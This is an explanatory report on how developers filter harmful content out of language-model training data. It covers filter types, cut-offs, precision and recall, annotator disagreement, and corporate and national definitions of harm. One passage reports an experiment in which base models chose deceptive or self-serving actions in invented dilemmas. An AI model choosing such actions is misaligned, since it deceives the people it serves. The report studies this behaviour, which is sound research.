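# What Counts as Harmful in AI Training Data, and Whether to Remove It

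## What does it mean to filter harmful content out of training data?

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT, learn from very large collections of text, much of it from the public web. The web contains pornography, racist abuse, instructions for making weapons and other material that developers do not want a model to repeat. Before training, developers run programs called filters to delete some of this material. Companies, governments and the public disagree about what filters should delete, and some researchers worry that a model trained without harmful text will be worse at recognising it.

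### The training stages, and where the filter sits

Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest stage. The developer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. After every batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Nothing in this procedure marks a passage as true, kind or legal, so a token in a racist rant counts the same as one in a history of racism. The result is a base model, which will continue almost any text in the same style. It makes a poor assistant because it may well continue a question with more questions.

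Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it further on example conversations, and then usually on pairs of answers in which one is better than the other. Some of these examples teach it to refuse certain requests.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) took fairly small models, with 6.9 billion parameters, through every stage of training. Pretraining used 500 billion tokens of web text, and a closing phase of base-model training, which they call midtraining, added 50 billion tokens of longer and better text. Post-training used 2.15 million conversations, 150,000 of them about safety, which came to only about 4 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of the text used in the earlier stages. Commercial models are far bigger. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text, some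 of it from Common Crawl, a public archive of some 250 billion web pages.

Developers can select data at each of these stages, as Albalak, Elazar and colleagues (2024) describe in *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models*. The argument about harmful content is mostly about pretraining data, which developers filter after crawling the web and before training begins. Nobody can read a corpus of that size, so software has to make nearly all the decisions. Mistakes also take a lot of computing to undo, because a developer who changes the filter has to train the model again to see the effect (each of the base models that Tice and colleagues trained took about 20,000 hours of processor time on high-end chips). One reason to filter this early is that existing methods struggle to remove knowledge that a model has already learned, as Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing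 Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, a report from the AI company Anthropic.

A filter on training data differs from a guardrail, which is a separate model that checks requests and answers once a system is in use. A guardrail can block an answer, but it doesn't change the underlying model.

### The main kinds of filter

*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) reviews 55 technical reports on language models and sorts their filtering methods into eight kinds. Knowing five of them is enough to follow the debate.

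The crudest filter is a blocklist of web addresses, which drops every page from a listed site without checking the text. FineWeb, a large public collection of web text, was filtered this way. *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024) notes that such lists may work well against pornography, which tends to be on dedicated sites, but do little about the abuse scattered over the rest of the web.

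A word blocklist does check the text itself, but only for particular strings. The best-known case is C4, a corpus that Google researchers released in 2020. They removed every page that contained any entry on the public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words", regardless of context.

Toxicity classifiers are meant to do better than that. A classifier is a model that assigns text to a category, and a toxicity classifier learns from examples that annotators have labelled as toxic or not. In *Dolma*, Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) built an open corpus of three trillion tokens. To filter it, they trained two small classifiers on a public set of labelled online comments, one for hate and one for sexual or otherwise "not safe for work" material. They scored each sentence with the classifiers, deleted those with high scores and kept the rest of the page.

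Quality classifiers remove some harmful text even though they have no category for harm. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier on Wikipedia, books and web pages that Reddit users had upvoted, then discarded pages that differed too much from them. Abuse rarely reads like an encyclopedia, so the filter removes much of it, along with a lot of harmless writing. Soldaini and colleagues dislike the word "quality" for that reason and call the criteria behind such filters "inherently ideological".

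The last kind is hardly a technique, since it covers developers who say only that they apply their own safety policy. Stranisci and Hardmeier quote the team behind Google's Gemini models, who "perform safety filtering to remove harmful content based on our policies". According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, the company filters out pornographic and violent content and content that breaks laws on child sexual abuse material. OpenAI writes of GPT-5.6 that its safety classifiers help "prevent or reduce" the use of harmful or sensitive content. Outsiders can't tell from these statements which of the methods above a developer used, or how strictly.

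In practice, developers apply several filters in sequence. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, wanted to remove text related to biological weapons from a corpus of more than 400 million documents. They first checked each document against a blocklist of about 6,000 technical terms and kept any that contained fewer than two of them. This step cleared more than 90% of the documents with very little computation. In the two-stage version, a classifier then decided which of the remaining documents to drop. Running a classifier on every document would have taken much more computation, and using the blocklist alone removes many ordinary biology papers.

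### Cut-offs and errors

A classifier gives each piece of text *x* a score *s(x)*, usually between 0 and 1, and the filter removes *x* whenever *s(x)* > *τ*, where *τ* is a cut-off that somebody has to choose. Lowering *τ* removes more harmful text, but also more harmless text.

The choice of cut-off can matter more than the choice of classifier. When building the Dolma corpus, Soldaini and colleagues tried two cut-offs on the same web text. At 0.4, the filters removed 5.5% to 7.3% of the text. At 0.0004, which deletes anything even slightly suspect, they removed 29.1% to 34.9%. Small test models trained on the more heavily filtered text generally did better on ordinary language tasks. The team still chose 0.4 to make sure the corpus was large enough, since they were aiming for two to three trillion tokens. The amount of toxic text in Dolma therefore depends partly on a target for corpus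 size.

At any cut-off, a filter misses some harmful text and wrongly removes some harmless text. Its recall is the share of all harmful text that it finds, and its precision is the share of the text it removes that is harmful. When harmful text is rare, a filter with high recall usually has low precision.

Suppose a corpus has 1 billion documents and 1% of them are harmful. Suppose also that a filter catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

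| Invented example | Filter removes | Filter keeps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful documents | 9 million | 1 million | 10 million |
| Harmless documents | 19.8 million | 970.2 million | 990 million |
| All documents | 28.8 million | 971.2 million | 1 billion |

The filter cut the share of harmful documents from one in a hundred to about one in a thousand. But 19.8 million of the 28.8 million documents it removed, about 69%, were harmless. This is mostly because harmful text is rare. There were 99 harmless documents for every harmful one before filtering, so even with a small error rate on harmless documents, the filter removed more of them than harmful ones.

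The real share of harmful documents can be higher or lower than 1%, depending on what the filter targets. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label three million pages from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb, and put the toxic share at 2.1% to 4.1%, though these figures are rough because the labels are imperfect. The invented filter would do better at those rates than at 1%. Harmless documents would make up 51% of what it removed at the lower rate and 34% at the higher. If only one document in a thousand were harmful, the figure would be 96%, and weapons-related biology is closer to that rate than swearing is.

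Real tools can also fall well short of 90% recall. Mendu and colleagues tested Perspective API, a widely used toxicity scorer from Google, on 491 web pages that experts had labelled. It found 51% of the toxic pages, with a precision of 80%. Toxic pages were much more common in that test set than on the web, so its precision on a raw crawl would probably be lower. Its recall was low partly because the experts' categories included misinformation and illegal activity, while Perspective mainly targets hateful and sexual language.

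A filter that throws away 2% of the harmless text probably doesn't do much damage if the losses are random. *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post on the biology experiments by EleutherAI, the non-profit that co-ran them, reports that the blocklist removed about a tenth of the training data with little damage to results on most general tests. The post suggests that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much.

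Filters are more likely to wrongly remove some kinds of text than others, though. Arnett and colleagues found the word "bitch" many times in a set of historical newspapers, where it always meant a dog or another animal. A toxicity classifier they tried on old texts gave high scores to passages with many capital letters, and seemed oversensitive to words such as "army" and "fear". Mendu and colleagues separate toxic pages from "topical" ones, which discuss a harm without promoting it, such as a news report on a riot or a medical page on suicide prevention. Topical pages made up 3.4% to 10.6% of their web data, more than toxic pages did. The pages their classifier wrongly marked as toxic were mostly reports of somebody else's hateful or violent act. A filter with an overall error rate of 2% can therefore have a far higher rate on pages about racism or self-harm, which might be useful to a model.

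### Four things that "harmful content" can mean

So far, "harmful" has meant whatever a filter is designed to remove. Developers use the word for at least four things, and the case for removal differs for each.

Some material is illegal to hold, most clearly child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI (2025) says it avoids and filters. Developers have no trade-off to weigh, because keeping such material is an offence even if it would help the model. The filtering tools also differ. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI mentions hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files, alongside keyword rules and classifiers. Albalak and colleagues note that illegal content has turned up in popular datasets.

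Other material is legal in most places but offensive or hurtful to read, such as slurs, harassment and gore. This is what most people mean by toxicity and what toxicity classifiers look for. It harms the people who read it, and which text counts as toxic depends a good deal on the reader. Soldaini and colleagues state that toxicity has no single definition.

Other material teaches a dangerous skill, and the harm comes from what somebody later does with it. Chen and colleagues filtered for information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A swear-word list or a hate classifier would find nothing in a paper on how a virus spreads between mammals, yet the paper may be useful to people who want a weapon as well as to people who develop vaccines. Researchers call this dual-use knowledge.

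Finally, some material may shift how a model behaves, even if no reader would object to it. Tice and colleagues trained one model without text about AI systems, including science fiction about malevolent machines such as HAL 9000. They then gave their models several thousand invented dilemmas, each offering an acceptable action and a self-serving or deceptive one. On the main set of questions, the base model trained on everything chose the bad action 45% of the time, and the one trained without the AI text chose it 31% of the time. By this measure, the AI text as a whole did some harm, even though it included material such as film synopses, which are legal, inoffensive and teach nobody to make anything dangerous. Developers have begun to act on this idea. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the composition of pretraining data among the areas where the company improved the alignment of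 GPT-6 Astra, meaning how far the model acts as its developer intends.

Evidence about filtering one kind of harmful content may not apply to another. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well against precise knowledge, which a model can get only from a small set of documents, and less well against propensities such as rudeness, which don't require precise knowledge. If they are right, whether filtering works depends on what it is meant to prevent, and we can learn little about filtering virology from an experiment on insults.

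### The two problems in one case: racist text

Racist text is mainly offensive material, though some of it is illegal in some countries and it may also affect a model's behaviour. It raises both difficulties that *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) discusses together.

People disagree about which text is racist. A pamphlet might demand that a minority be driven out of the country, a newspaper article from 1910 might describe a poor district in the condescending language of its day, and a historian's essay might quote both. Arnett and colleagues rate text on a scale from 0 to 3, where 0 covers objective mention of stereotypes and 3 covers open promotion of hatred. The pamphlet is a 3 and the essay is presumably a 0. The newspaper article could be a 1 or a 2, depending on whether the rater thinks it implies a prejudice or clearly expresses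 one. The three language models they tried as raters disagreed even with the scale written out. GPT-3.5 tended to score below the human annotators, Claude 3 Haiku often gave a 3 where the annotators had not, and Llama 3.1 came close to them. The comparison with human annotators used only 15 passages, so it is weak evidence about which model rates best, but it shows that a written definition leaves room for judgement.

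Even if everyone agrees about the pamphlet, a developer may want a model that can help a moderator spot racist posts, or that notices when a user is asking it to write one. Both tasks require the model to tell racist text from other text, and a model that has never processed any racist text may be bad at that. Removing the pamphlet could therefore make the model worse at recognising racism as well as less likely to produce it.

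The two problems also make each other worse. A filter that cannot distinguish the essay from the pamphlet deletes both, including the essay's explanation of what was wrong with the pamphlet.

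## Why do people disagree about what is harmful?

When Arnett and colleagues had language models rate racist passages, the models disagreed even with a written scale to follow. People disagree about such text too. In the HateXplain dataset, three annotators labelled each of about 20,000 online posts as hateful, offensive or normal. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) reports that the annotators disagreed on 48.7% of the posts in the training set. Toxicity classifiers learn from labels like these, so what a filter removes depends partly on how such disagreements were resolved.

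### Measuring agreement

Raw percentages make agreement look better than it is. If almost every post in a set is harmless, two annotators who answer "harmless" nearly every time without reading anything will agree on most of the posts. Researchers therefore use statistics that correct for chance. A common one is Krippendorff's alpha:

*α* = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is how much the annotators actually disagree, and *D*ₑ is how much they would disagree if somebody shuffled their labels at random among the posts. Alpha is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance.

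Suppose annotators call 10% of comments toxic. Two labels picked at random will then differ 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). If two annotators differ on 13% of the comments, alpha is 1 − 0.13/0.18, or about 0.28. They agree on 87% of the comments, but they would agree on 82% by chance.

Real alpha values are often about that low. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) reports an alpha of 0.27 for 107,620 comments that 17,172 people rated for toxicity. It reports 0.24 for DICES, in which 123 people each rated the same 350 chatbot conversations for safety, and 0.44 for a politeness dataset.

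Agreement also depends on the kind of harm. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) measures agreement with Fleiss' kappa, another chance-corrected statistic, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Annotators sorting posts into hateful, offensive and neutral scored 0.50 overall. Their average score across languages was 0.71 for adult content but only 0.25 for scams, although raw agreement was above 97% for both.

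Alpha can be low even when people agree about the clear cases. The DICES conversations include many borderline cases because the users were trying to provoke the chatbot. Annotators can agree very well on sets that contain only clear hate and clear non-hate, even with minimal guidelines, as Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*.

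### Members of the targeted group and outsiders

In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) tested whether members of a group judge posts about it differently from other people. They used machine-written posts about eight groups: Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQ+, Mexican and Muslim people, and women. They also had a language model write short conversations around many of the posts, which brought the total to 6,822 items. Six people rated each item from 1 (benign) to 5 (extremely toxic), three from the group in question and three from outside it. All 828 annotators lived in the United States, and all judged whether the post would be toxic to that group.

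The two panels disagreed on 27.5% of the items. In most of these cases, the outsiders saw harm where the group saw none, which the researchers call "amplified harm". In the rest, the outsiders saw no harm where the group did, which they call "missed harm". Amplified harm was especially common for posts about women, Jewish people, LGBTQ+ people and Black people. For posts about Asian people, missed harm was more common than amplified harm. For the remaining three groups, the two errors were closer to equally common.

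Calling these "errors" relies on the reasonable assumption that the group is right about what harms it. Some of the 27.5% is also probably due to chance. Two panels of three drawn from the same population would differ on many borderline posts, particularly when agreement is low, as it was in this dataset (alpha was between 0.30 and 0.47, depending on the group). But chance can't explain why the disagreements lean in one direction for posts about women and in the other for posts about Asian people, and the differences in ratings were statistically significant.

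### Images and countries

*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025), which presents the DIVE study, shows how much of the disagreement follows demographic lines. The researchers recruited 637 people in 30 groups defined by age, gender and ethnicity, such as young Black women. Participants rated how harmful 1,000 AI-generated images were, seeing each image with its prompt. Each image received between 20 and about 30 ratings. Agreement was 0.24, about the same as for the chatbot conversations, but the researchers had deliberately picked images that earlier raters had disagreed about, so agreement would probably have been higher on a random sample.

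The average differences between groups were small. The probability that a random woman gives a higher harm score than a random man is 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. It is 0.57 for a Black rater compared with a White rater, and 0.503 for a rater from Generation Z compared with one from Generation X. These small differences can still change particular decisions. In simulations with panels of five, out of 450 images in the bias category, panels of South Asian, Latino or Black raters each tended to flag 24 to 28 that panels of everybody else passed.

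Most of the disagreement must therefore lie within the groups. Raters in most groups agreed with each other barely more than with outsiders. The clearest exception was Black raters from Generation Z, who agreed with one another about 1.4 times as much as with everyone else. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of reclaimed slurs, also finds that attitudes vary within a community, so simply dividing people into members and outsiders misses much of this variation.

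People's judgments vary by country more for some harms than for others. Röttger and colleagues cite a comparison of eight countries by Jiang and colleagues (2021), in which people differed strongly over how harmful sexually explicit language is. But people in all eight countries considered support for mass murder or human trafficking very harmful. Differences between individuals may be larger than differences between countries. Salminen and colleagues reported this for online hate in a 2018 study, cited by Suvarna and colleagues, titled "Online hate interpretation varies by country, but more by individual".

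### Four causes of disagreement

Some disagreements are only about the meaning of a word. In 42.6% of the disputed posts in HateXplain's test set, none of the three annotators thought the post was normal, but they split over whether it was hateful or merely offensive. "Harmful" is even vaguer, since it can mean harmful to me or to somebody else. The DIVE raters judged both, and rated harm to others higher than harm to themselves. They also saw different harms in the same picture. *Just a strange pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) describes an image made from the prompt "A secretary sitting on the table". Nineteen raters gave sexual content as a reason for calling it harmful, 18 gave stereotyping, and four said it was not harmful. A clearer guideline can fix this kind of disagreement by specifying which harm to look for, and to whom.

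Other disagreements come from missing context. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a reclaimed slur, which may or may not be hate speech depending on who wrote it. Counter-speech can also be misread without context. *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026) quotes a Reddit thread where a user asks, more or less, whether a guest who saw the host raping his sister should keep quiet because it's the host's house. The comment looks vile in isolation, but it replies to somebody who thinks Ukrainian refugees in Poland should not join a Pride parade, and the annotators classed it as counter-speech. Old documents are easy to misjudge as well. In 2018 Facebook apologised after labelling part of the US Declaration of Independence as hate speech.

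Knowing who wrote a text, when, and in reply to what would settle many of these cases. Web pages often leave this information out, and even when they include it, filters that score one sentence at a time, like those used for the Dolma corpus, don't use it. Annotators also need a rule for quotations, because an annotator who knows that a textbook is quoting a slur still has to know whether quoted slurs count as harmful.

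Context doesn't always reduce disagreement. When Suvarna and colleagues placed posts in machine-written conversations, group members and outsiders disagreed less about posts on Asian and Black people but more about posts on the other six groups. Real conversations might have worked better, but the annotators in *ToxiREX* read real threads, and their agreement on which comments were counter-speech averaged only 0.19.

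People may also agree on what a text means but expect different consequences from it. Two biologists can both fear a man-made pandemic, yet disagree about whether a paper on virus transmission makes one more likely. Beliefs like these seem to affect ratings. In *PluriHarms* (2026), 100 people each rated 150 prompts and judged prompts more harmful when the risk was imminent or the harm tangible. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found that some raters of the DICES conversations objected when the chatbot asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. Such a question might draw the user further into the topic or have no effect.

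In principle, more evidence can resolve factual disputes about harm. For example, one could measure what users do after a follow-up question. But disputes that look factual can also stem partly from different professional frameworks and norms. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports that board-certified psychiatrists failed to agree reliably on whether chatbots' responses were therapeutically appropriate, and attributes this to such differences. If psychiatrists can't agree on these responses, hiring better-qualified annotators won't be enough to settle the disagreement.

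The remaining source of disagreement is values. Two people can agree on what an erotic story describes, who wrote it and what it does to its readers, and still disagree about whether it is harmful, because one cares more about decency and the other about free expression. More evidence or a clearer guideline wouldn't change either person's mind, though a guideline can tell them both which view to apply. It can also be hard to tell a vague rule from a clash of values. Oesterling and colleagues give the example of a rule that an AI system should encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". To make that rule precise, someone has to decide whose idea of freedom counts.

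### Is it mostly careless labelling?

Some researchers think this account is too generous to annotators. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) argues that noisy task design and human error cause disagreement even on seemingly simple tasks, and that such disagreement should be resolved rather than preserved. It accepts that some tasks are subjective. But if most disagreement about harm came from noisy design and error, developers could largely resolve it by training annotators properly and writing better instructions.

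Raters sometimes make mistakes. DICES raters were supposed to judge only the chatbot's reply, but Oesterling and colleagues found that some marked a conversation as unsafe whenever the user had said something harmful. The best evidence that better instructions help comes from Röttger and colleagues, who randomly split 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and gave them all the same 200 Twitter posts.

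| What the annotators received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A question about whether they personally found the post hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

This very large effect suggests that much of the disagreement in published datasets comes from vague instructions. The short definition did not help, so a developer who defines "toxic" in a sentence or two can expect annotators to rely on their own opinions.

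The evidence that carelessness causes disagreement is weaker. HateXplain annotators highlighted the words that justified their labels, so Muhumuza and colleagues checked whether people who disagreed had relied on the same words. For each pair of annotators who split between "hateful" and "offensive", they divided the number of words both had highlighted by the number at least one had highlighted. The average overlap was 0.59, against 0.57 for pairs who chose the same label, and some pairs had highlighted identical words. Inattentive readers would probably have overlapped less when they disagreed. Vague instructions could still be a cause, because people can read the same words closely and not know what counts as "offensive" rather than "hateful". With only three annotators per post, some splits could also be mistakes.

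In DIVE, Rastogi and colleagues left everyone who failed their attention checks out of the main results, and agreement was still 0.24. People are also fairly consistent with themselves. In *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (2021), five researchers labelled similar toxic posts the same way about 86% to 91% of the time, though we can't learn much about annotators in general from five people. *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021) found that posts with low agreement still helped to train offensive-language classifiers, which random labels would not do.

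A few researchers have tried to count the causes of disagreement. According to *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of this literature, Sandri and colleagues (2023) distinguished sloppy labelling, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity, and found that subjectivity was the main cause in offensive-language detection. Schouten and colleagues had annotators review their own disagreements about 47 English comments. One question asked what kind of thing a comment implied about its subject, such as a bad quality or bad behaviour. The annotators had originally given the same answer for 38% of the comments. They attributed the disagreement to error in 11% of the comments and to a real difference in perspective in 15%. In 23% they decided that the different answers were all correct, and the rest were mixed or unresolved. The sample is small and includes only comments that the annotators already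 agreed were toxic, so it provides evidence about disagreements over why a comment is toxic, but little about disagreements over whether it is toxic.

Overall, carelessness looks like a minor cause of disagreement and vague instructions like a major one. But the detailed guidelines in the Twitter experiment worked by getting people to apply somebody else's definition of hate, and we don't know whether anyone changed their mind about the posts. That may be enough for a developer who only wants consistent labels. Whoever writes the guidelines still has to settle the disagreement, though, and Röttger and colleagues themselves warn that this can mean disregarding the views of people who weren't involved.

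### What majority voting does

Most datasets settle disagreements by majority vote. Suppose 20% of the available annotators find a certain kind of joke harmful, and a developer picks annotators at random for each joke. The share of these jokes labeled "harmful" then depends on how many annotators the developer picks per joke.

| Annotators per joke | Share of jokes labelled harmful |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
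| 3 | 10.4% |
| 5 | 5.8% |
| 11 | 1.2% |

With three annotators, for example, the 20% win a majority vote with probability 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104. A bigger panel lowers that probability, which is what the developer would want if the 20% were making careless mistakes. But if they are the people the jokes are about, a bigger panel removes nearly every trace of their opinion. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so it matters a great deal whether the disagreement is error.

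A classifier trained on the majority labels also gets no information about how close the vote was. Muhumuza and colleagues trained one on HateXplain, and it matched the majority label on about 80% of the posts annotators had agreed on but only 58% of the disputed ones. Some of that drop was inevitable, since the "correct" label for a disputed post is itself contested. The classifier's confidence is more worrying. When it mislabeled a post on the borderline between hateful and offensive, its confidence still averaged 71%. A filter with a cut-off on such scores would treat many of these posts as clear cases.

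A developer can instead train on the proportions of votes, so that a two-to-one vote becomes 67% and 33%, or follow *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) and train a model to predict each annotator's label separately. Muhumuza and colleagues tried both. Training on the proportions did not significantly change accuracy. Predicting each annotator's label and averaging the results lowered accuracy on disputed posts to 55%, but it also lowered the model's average confidence in its errors on those posts to 50%, which would make it easier to send doubtful posts to a person. Averaging may be part of the problem, because it merges the separate opinions again.

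Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026), in *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks*, instead let the developer choose how much weight each group of annotators gets. Their model estimates how likely each group is to call a post toxic, multiplies each estimate by that group's weight, and adds up the results. Suppose the estimate is 0.8 for the targeted group and 0.3 for each of three other groups. If the targeted group gets all the weight, the result is 0.8 and the post counts as toxic. With equal weights, the result is (0.8 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3) / 4, or about 0.43, and the post does not count as toxic. Choosing the weights means deciding whose judgement should count. Using a majority vote also involves that decision, because it gives more weight to whichever groups supply more annotators.

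Changing who is on the panel may solve much of the problem. Suvarna and colleagues trained the same model on three sets of labels and tested each version against the targeted groups' own judgements. The model was 72.3% accurate when trained on labels from outsiders, 75.2% with labels from group members, and 74.9% with a majority vote of both. On the test set of 669 posts, the majority-vote version got only about two more posts wrong than the group-member version, probably because half the votes came from the targeted group. But recruiting panels like this means asking people to read abuse aimed at themselves, and Muhumuza and colleagues say that they should at least get fair pay, clear warnings, mental-health support and a free choice about taking part.

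Another option is to start from the majority's rules and add whatever rules smaller groups seem to follow, as Oesterling and colleagues suggest. Their method can only make more material count as unsafe. It would catch harm that outsiders miss, but it would not correct cases where outsiders wrongly think a post harms the group, which were more common in *ModelCitizens*. A training-data filter built this way would delete text that any one group objected to, including text that the people it describes consider harmless.

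## How do companies and governments define harmful content?

AI companies define harm in their usage policies and guardrails, and governments define it in laws, technical standards and purchasing contracts. Few of these definitions concern training data directly. A guardrail's categories, for example, describe requests to a chatbot and its answers. But these categories are among the most detailed statements of what a company considers harmful, and anyone can run an openly released guardrail over a corpus to see what it flags.

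### The lists that companies use

Qwen3Guard is a family of guardrails from the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) lists nine categories of harmful content: violence, non-violent illegal acts, sexual content, personal information, suicide and self-harm, unethical acts, politically sensitive topics, copyright violation, and "jailbreaks", which are attempts to override a model's instructions. Some of the definitions are broad. "Unethical acts" includes hate speech, insults, stereotypes and extremism. The sexual category covers any sexual reference to a person, so a strict reader would flag many novels.

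Qwen3Guard's category for politically sensitive topics covers only the deliberate spread of demonstrably false information about government actions, historical events or public figures, where this could deceive the public or harm society. The guardrail may not follow that definition in practice. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested three guardrails on 257,210 web sentences that had passed four common training-data filters. Politically sensitive topics accounted for 22.8% of Qwen3Guard's unsafe verdicts. A single sentence rarely shows that its author was deliberately lying, so these verdicts were probably based partly on the subject.

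Qwen3Guard also has a "controversial" label, for text whose harmfulness depends on the context or on whose policy applies. To find examples, the Qwen team trained two versions of a classifier on half of their data, varying the mix of safe and unsafe examples so that one version flagged more than the other. They ran both on the other half, labeled text controversial if only one version flagged it, and then repeated the process with the halves swapped. Users can run the guardrail in strict mode, which treats controversial text as unsafe, or in loose mode, which treats it as safe. The two cut-offs are convenient, but the label mostly identifies text that is borderline for a classifier, and people could still disagree about a passage that both versions confidently flag.

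Meta's Llama Guard 3 has fourteen categories: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex crimes, child sexual exploitation, defamation, specialised advice (such as medical or legal advice), privacy, intellectual property, indiscriminate weapons, hate, suicide and self-harm, sexual content, elections, and abuse of code interpreters. Stranisci and colleagues trace them to Meta's usage policy. Meta's documentation for the model also links them to a hazard list from MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks. Version 1.0 of the consortium's safety benchmark, AILuminate, uses the first twelve categories and treats two of them, sexual content and specialised advice, as "contextual" hazards, which may be acceptable in one product but not in another.

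The two companies' written lists overlap a good deal, but the guardrails flag different things. Among the sentences that the filters had passed, 68.6% of Llama Guard's unsafe labels were for intellectual property or privacy. For the third guardrail, MD-Judge, which uses an academic list of 66 categories, 75.1% were for "representation and toxicity".

### How far the policies overlap

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* compares 16 policies from nine AI developers with eight government documents from the EU, the US and China. The researchers read each document line by line and sorted every risk they found into a hierarchy, with four broad areas at the top and 314 specific risks at the bottom. Most of their comparisons use a middle level with 45 categories.

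All 13 sets of company policies mention harassment, privacy violations, sensitive data and criminal activity, and 12 mention child sexual abuse content. Baidu's user agreement is the exception, but the omission doesn't mean Baidu permits such content, since producing and distributing it is a crime in China, as it is in the EU and the US. Llama Guard and MLCommons both have a category for child sexual exploitation, and no other kind of harmful content has such wide agreement.

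The policies agree much less on other kinds of content. Only the two Chinese companies in the study, DeepSeek and Baidu, have policies that cover "offensive language" or "disrupting social order". It is odd that hardly any of these policies prohibit users from generating swear words, since developers have often filtered such words out of training data, as Google's researchers did for C4. Only Stability AI, which makes image generators, explicitly covers non-consensual nudity.

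Policies under the same heading can also forbid different things. The researchers split harassment into 11 risks, such as threats, trolling and doxxing, and no company covered more than six. Under the heading "celebrating suffering", Cohere forbids belittling victims, Mistral forbids denying events such as the Holocaust, and DeepSeek and Baidu forbid whitewashing wars of aggression.

The EU documents mention 23 of the 45 categories, but the AI Act attaches binding requirements to only seven, so the number of categories mentioned is a poor guide to legal force. The US part of the comparison is also out of date because it relies on President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

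### China's limit on each data source

China has the most specific rules on training data. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), national standard GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. It applies to companies that offer generative AI services to the public and lists 31 risks in five groups.

| Group | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violating "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion of state power, harming the national image, promoting terrorism, ethnic hatred or pornography |
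| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or occupation |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, revealing trade secrets |
| Violating other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy, endangering health |
| Falling short in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers, for example about medicine |

The first 29 risks make up most of what the standard calls "illegal and unhealthy information", a phrase from Chinese internet regulation. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, an earlier version of the requirements, links the phrase to 11 illegal and nine unhealthy types of content in China's general rules for online material.

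Before collecting data from a source, a developer must check a random sample. If more than 5% of the content is illegal or unhealthy, the developer may not collect from that source. After collection, the developer must check another sample, and may not train on the source if the share is above 5%. All remaining data must then go through a filter, which can use keywords, classifiers or manual checks.

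Suppose a history forum has 10,000 pages and 600 of them contain listed material. At 6%, the developer can't use any of the forum, including the 9,400 pages without such material. If only 400 pages contain it, the developer can use the forum after filtering it. The result also depends on what counts as a source, which can be a single web domain, a data supplier or an entire open dataset. The toxic shares that Mendu and colleagues found in three large web datasets were all below 5%, so each dataset might pass as a single source even though many domains within it would fail. The Chinese list includes material they didn't look for, such as copyright infringement, so the true share under the standard could be much higher.

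The standard's reference methods call for a library of at least 10,000 keywords, with at least 200 for each risk in the "socialist core values" group and 100 for each kind of discrimination. But a developer can't delete everything about politics and have the model refuse political questions, because the model has to answer all questions except obviously extreme ones and attempts to elicit prohibited content. Developers test this with at least 500 questions on subjects that include China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs".

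"GB/T" marks a standard as recommended rather than mandatory, though this one also supports the registration process for AI services. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei Cloud helped draft it, so its methods are presumably acceptable to large companies. In *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025), CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, questions how closely companies will follow such standards while they are rushing to release new models.

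### Illegal content in the EU, ideological bias in the US

The EU has no comparable list. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data and to respect copyright, but it doesn't specify what other text they must exclude. EU law relies instead on the term "illegal content". The Digital Services Act of 2022, which governs online platforms rather than AI training, defines this as information that breaks EU law or any member state's law that is compatible with EU law.

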